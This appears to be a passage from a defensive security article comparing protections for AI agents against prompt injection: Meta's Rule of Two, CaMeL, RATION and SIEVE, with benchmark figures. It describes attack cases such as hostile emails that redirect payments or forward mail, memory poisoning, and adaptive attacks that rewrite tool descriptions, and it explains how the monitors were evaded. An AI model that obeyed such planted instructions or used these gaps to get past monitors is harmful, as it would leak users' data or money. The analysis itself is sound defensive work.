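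Decoy secrets help the owner notice a theft. The Dragos study used them to catch thieves at AI providers, and a company can place a fake key next to its real ones. No legitimate task needs the fake key, so any use of it triggers an alarm. If a folder holds one real key and four convincing fakes, a thief who tries one at random has an 80% chance of triggering the alarm. But a decoy doesn't help when an attacker tricks the assistant into making a payment through the broker, because the attacker never handles a key. It also can't recover a client file that the thief copied at the same time.

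### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these restrictions into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. A person or another reliable check has to approve its actions.

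Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that a spammer wants to use to forward the owner's private mail. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders. They can remove B by running the assistant without real private data, for example in a test environment. They can remove C by letting it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change configuration during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

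Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the rule the best practical advice available. Unlike his own trifecta, it covers actions such as deleting files. The same post discusses *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Published evaluations had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and human attackers in a competition with 500 participants beat all of them.

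Willison soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, even though an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage without access to private data. Meta has since relabelled the diagram and describes the rule as a minimum. Meta had already warned in its original post that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example because a user blindly confirms a warning.

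Because the limit applies to one session at a time, an agent with A and C could save a hostile instruction in its memory, and a later session with B and C could read it. The developer would have to treat that memory as untrustworthy input. OpenAI's guide lists this kind of memory poisoning among the failures that companies should test for.

The rule also doesn't depend on how large the loss could be. An API key with a $20 spending cap and a customer database could both count as sensitive access. A developer who follows the rule strictly would supervise an agent with all three properties in either case, although the API key's owner could reasonably accept the risk. The rule is most useful when the loss is large or nobody can estimate it.

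### CaMeL's separation of plans from data

CaMeL, a design from the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, lets an agent use private data and outside content in the same task without letting the outside content determine the actions. Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay the invoice in Friday's email from a supplier. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and pay. A second model reads the email and fills in the two values, but it can't use tools. Conventional software then runs the steps and records where each value came from.

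If the email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox, the second model may try to follow it, but cannot send anything or add a step to the plan. This guarantees that untrusted content cannot change which actions the agent takes, though it can still change the values used in those actions. A fraudulent email could supply the thief's account number, so the company needs a policy that allows payments only to accounts on its supplier list. The program can enforce this policy because it has a record that the number came from an email.

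The guarantee does not cover text that misleads the user, so a hostile document can still make a requested summary false. The guarantee also holds only if the request and the tool descriptions are genuine and someone has written suitable policies.

Willison welcomed CaMeL as a promising exception to years of "alarmingly little progress". Its main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks with it. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system of the same name as the paper on four sets of simulated agent tasks. The table gives the attack success rate, then the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

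| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | ASB | DTap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62.5%; 86.0% | 53.7%; 68.3% | 46.8%; 77.8% | 38.7%; 80.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2%; 42.5% | 0.2%; 0.0% | 19.0%; 44.8% | 28.4%; 68.7% |
| RATION | 0.0%; 83.6% | 1.4%; 63.3% | 0.0%; 80.0% | 16.5%; 80.4% |

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks but completed only half as many tasks as the undefended agent. It completed none on AgentDyn, where the agent has to revise its plan as it learns more. A fixed plan doesn't suit a request such as "deal with whatever this email asks for". The 28.4% on DTap doesn't necessarily contradict the guarantee, because some attacks there change the tool descriptions that a planner has to rely on. Du and colleagues also ran CaMeL themselves to compare it with their own system, so another team might get better results from it.

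### RATION's limits on accumulated actions

RATION limits what the agent may do during a task without fixing the plan in advance. The idea goes back to a 2004 report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. The report proposed that decisions about access to information should explicitly account for how much risk is acceptable. Du and colleagues suggest that few organisations adopted the idea because ordinary permissions worked well enough for people. An agent acts much faster than a person, and a series of permitted actions can add up to serious harm. For example, a hostile log entry could make an agent restart a service repeatedly, which would keep the service offline even though each restart is permitted.

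Researchers from Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers published RATION in October 2026. Before each task, a language model extracts explicit limits from the user's request, such as the permitted recipient of an email, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a maximum of three messages. It also assigns the task to a category. RATION uses records of past runs in that category, all without attacks, to set a list of permitted tools and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact someone outside, and the number of tokens used. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of those runs.

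A monitor with fixed rules then checks every tool call. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool not on the list. If a call would exceed a threshold, the monitor holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises that threshold by half.

In one example, a user asks the agent to process a quote and email an acknowledgement to a named person. The quote contains instructions to also send it to an outside auditor and add the auditor to the system. The monitor blocks the email because the user never named that recipient. It later intervenes when the additional changes exceed the usual number for such tasks, and the agent drops them.

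RATION reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% on DTap and to at most 1.4% on the other three benchmarks, with little loss of completed work. On DTap, when attacks were present, the agent completed slightly more tasks with RATION (69.1%) than without it (65.7%).

Most of the protection came from the user's explicit limits. On AgentDyn, they lowered the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of tools then lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds lowered it to 1.4%. In DTap's telecom tasks, the explicit limits and tool list together lowered it from 42.3% to 6.4%, and the thresholds made no further difference. An owner could therefore get much of the benefit by stating the recipient and maximum amount in each request and having a program enforce them.

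The 16.5% is also an average over 14 kinds of work. In DTap's legal tasks, 34.7% of attacks still succeeded, which is far too high for a firm with confidential client files. The tests used GPT-5.4 on DTap and the older GPT-4.1 elsewhere, so a more robust model might do better.

Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how RATION worked and could revise each attack over up to 200 runs. On the telecom tasks, the success rate rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. All the successful adaptive attacks changed the descriptions of the agent's tools. One added a false billing rule, so the agent looked up a bill of $75.89 and told the user it was $80. The monitor missed this because it checks tool calls but not answers. When the researchers restored the genuine descriptions before each run, the adaptive success rate fell to 1.2%. That is still 240 times the limit for the payment key with a $10,000 cap,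 so a company would need both a broker and a more robust model.

### Normal behaviour and costly behaviour

RATION bases its thresholds on what agents normally do, not on how much loss the owner could accept. A $1 million payment takes one tool call and may use few tokens, while a hundred harmless spreadsheet edits could exceed a threshold. A maximum payment applies only if the user states one, so a request to "pay this week's invoices" sets none. The thresholds are also not hard caps, since a threshold is 7.6 times its original value after five interventions.

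Du and colleagues invite developers to add measures suited to their own field. For the payment key, the monitor could add up the payments and stop them at $10,000, regardless of the request. For client records, it could count the people whose files the agent has opened.

Counting actions is more useful against accidents, in which an agent often tries one workaround after another. In 12 web tasks where the requested page was missing, an undefended agent acted unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for example by searching parts of the site the user had not mentioned. With RATION, the agent did nothing unsafe in 12 runs. The difference is large, but 12 runs are too few to show that such accidents are rare with RATION, since the 95% upper bound on their rate is 22%.

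The thresholds also interrupt some legitimate work. If future tasks resemble past ones, about 5% will exceed each threshold, so the three together will affect 5% to 15% of tasks. For the company with 200 coding sessions a day, that is 10 to 30 interruptions a day. In the tests the agent just reconsidered, but Du and colleagues expect a real product to ask the user. Setting the thresholds at the 99th percentile would reduce the interruptions to 2 to 6 a day. Users would then be less likely to approve requests out of habit, but more unusual behaviour would get through.

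SIEVE, a defence by Liang, Hu and colleagues, gives each tool a risk score based on the consequences of a mistake. Reading a file scores 0.1, sending an email 0.5, deleting a file 0.9 and transferring money 1.0. SIEVE first compares each action with a plan derived from the user's request and runs it if it clearly fits. For other actions, it calculates

0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × relevance + 0.1 × source reliability + 0.1 × (1 - risk)

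A language model rates how necessary the action is for the task. SIEVE approves actions with a total score of at least 0.8, blocks those with 0.5 or less, and refers the rest to the user.

An action's consequences have little effect on this total. Replacing a file read with a money transfer lowers it by only 0.09, so a transfer with full marks on the other three measures scores 0.9 and goes ahead without confirmation. Transfers of $5 and $5 million get the same score. Reading a file also counts as nearly harmless, even if the file holds a password. An owner who wants approval to depend on the stakes would do better to require it for every transfer above a fixed amount, whatever its score.

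SIEVE still reduced the attack success rate from 33.1% to 5.94% on AgentLure, a benchmark in which hostile text poses as part of the task, and completed 97.5% of tasks when there was no attack. Liang and colleagues found that in all 19 successful attacks, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, such as a calendar event, and the attacker had replaced those instructions. Asking the user might not have helped, because the user may not know what the original event contained.

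### Secrets whose loss cannot be capped

The National Cyber Security Centre's recommended steps for developers and security teams include being aware of the risk that remains after mitigation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. The Record reports that David C advises managing that risk through "careful design, build, and operation".

A company can follow this advice for a payment key by adding a broker, a daily limit and a daily check of its payments. A dissident's address book has no equivalent of the $10,000 cap, because one leaked name could lead to an arrest. If the required attack success rate is too low to demonstrate, the dissident should keep the address book out of the assistant's reach. The assistant can still sort newsletters in a separate account that has never held a message from anyone in the book.
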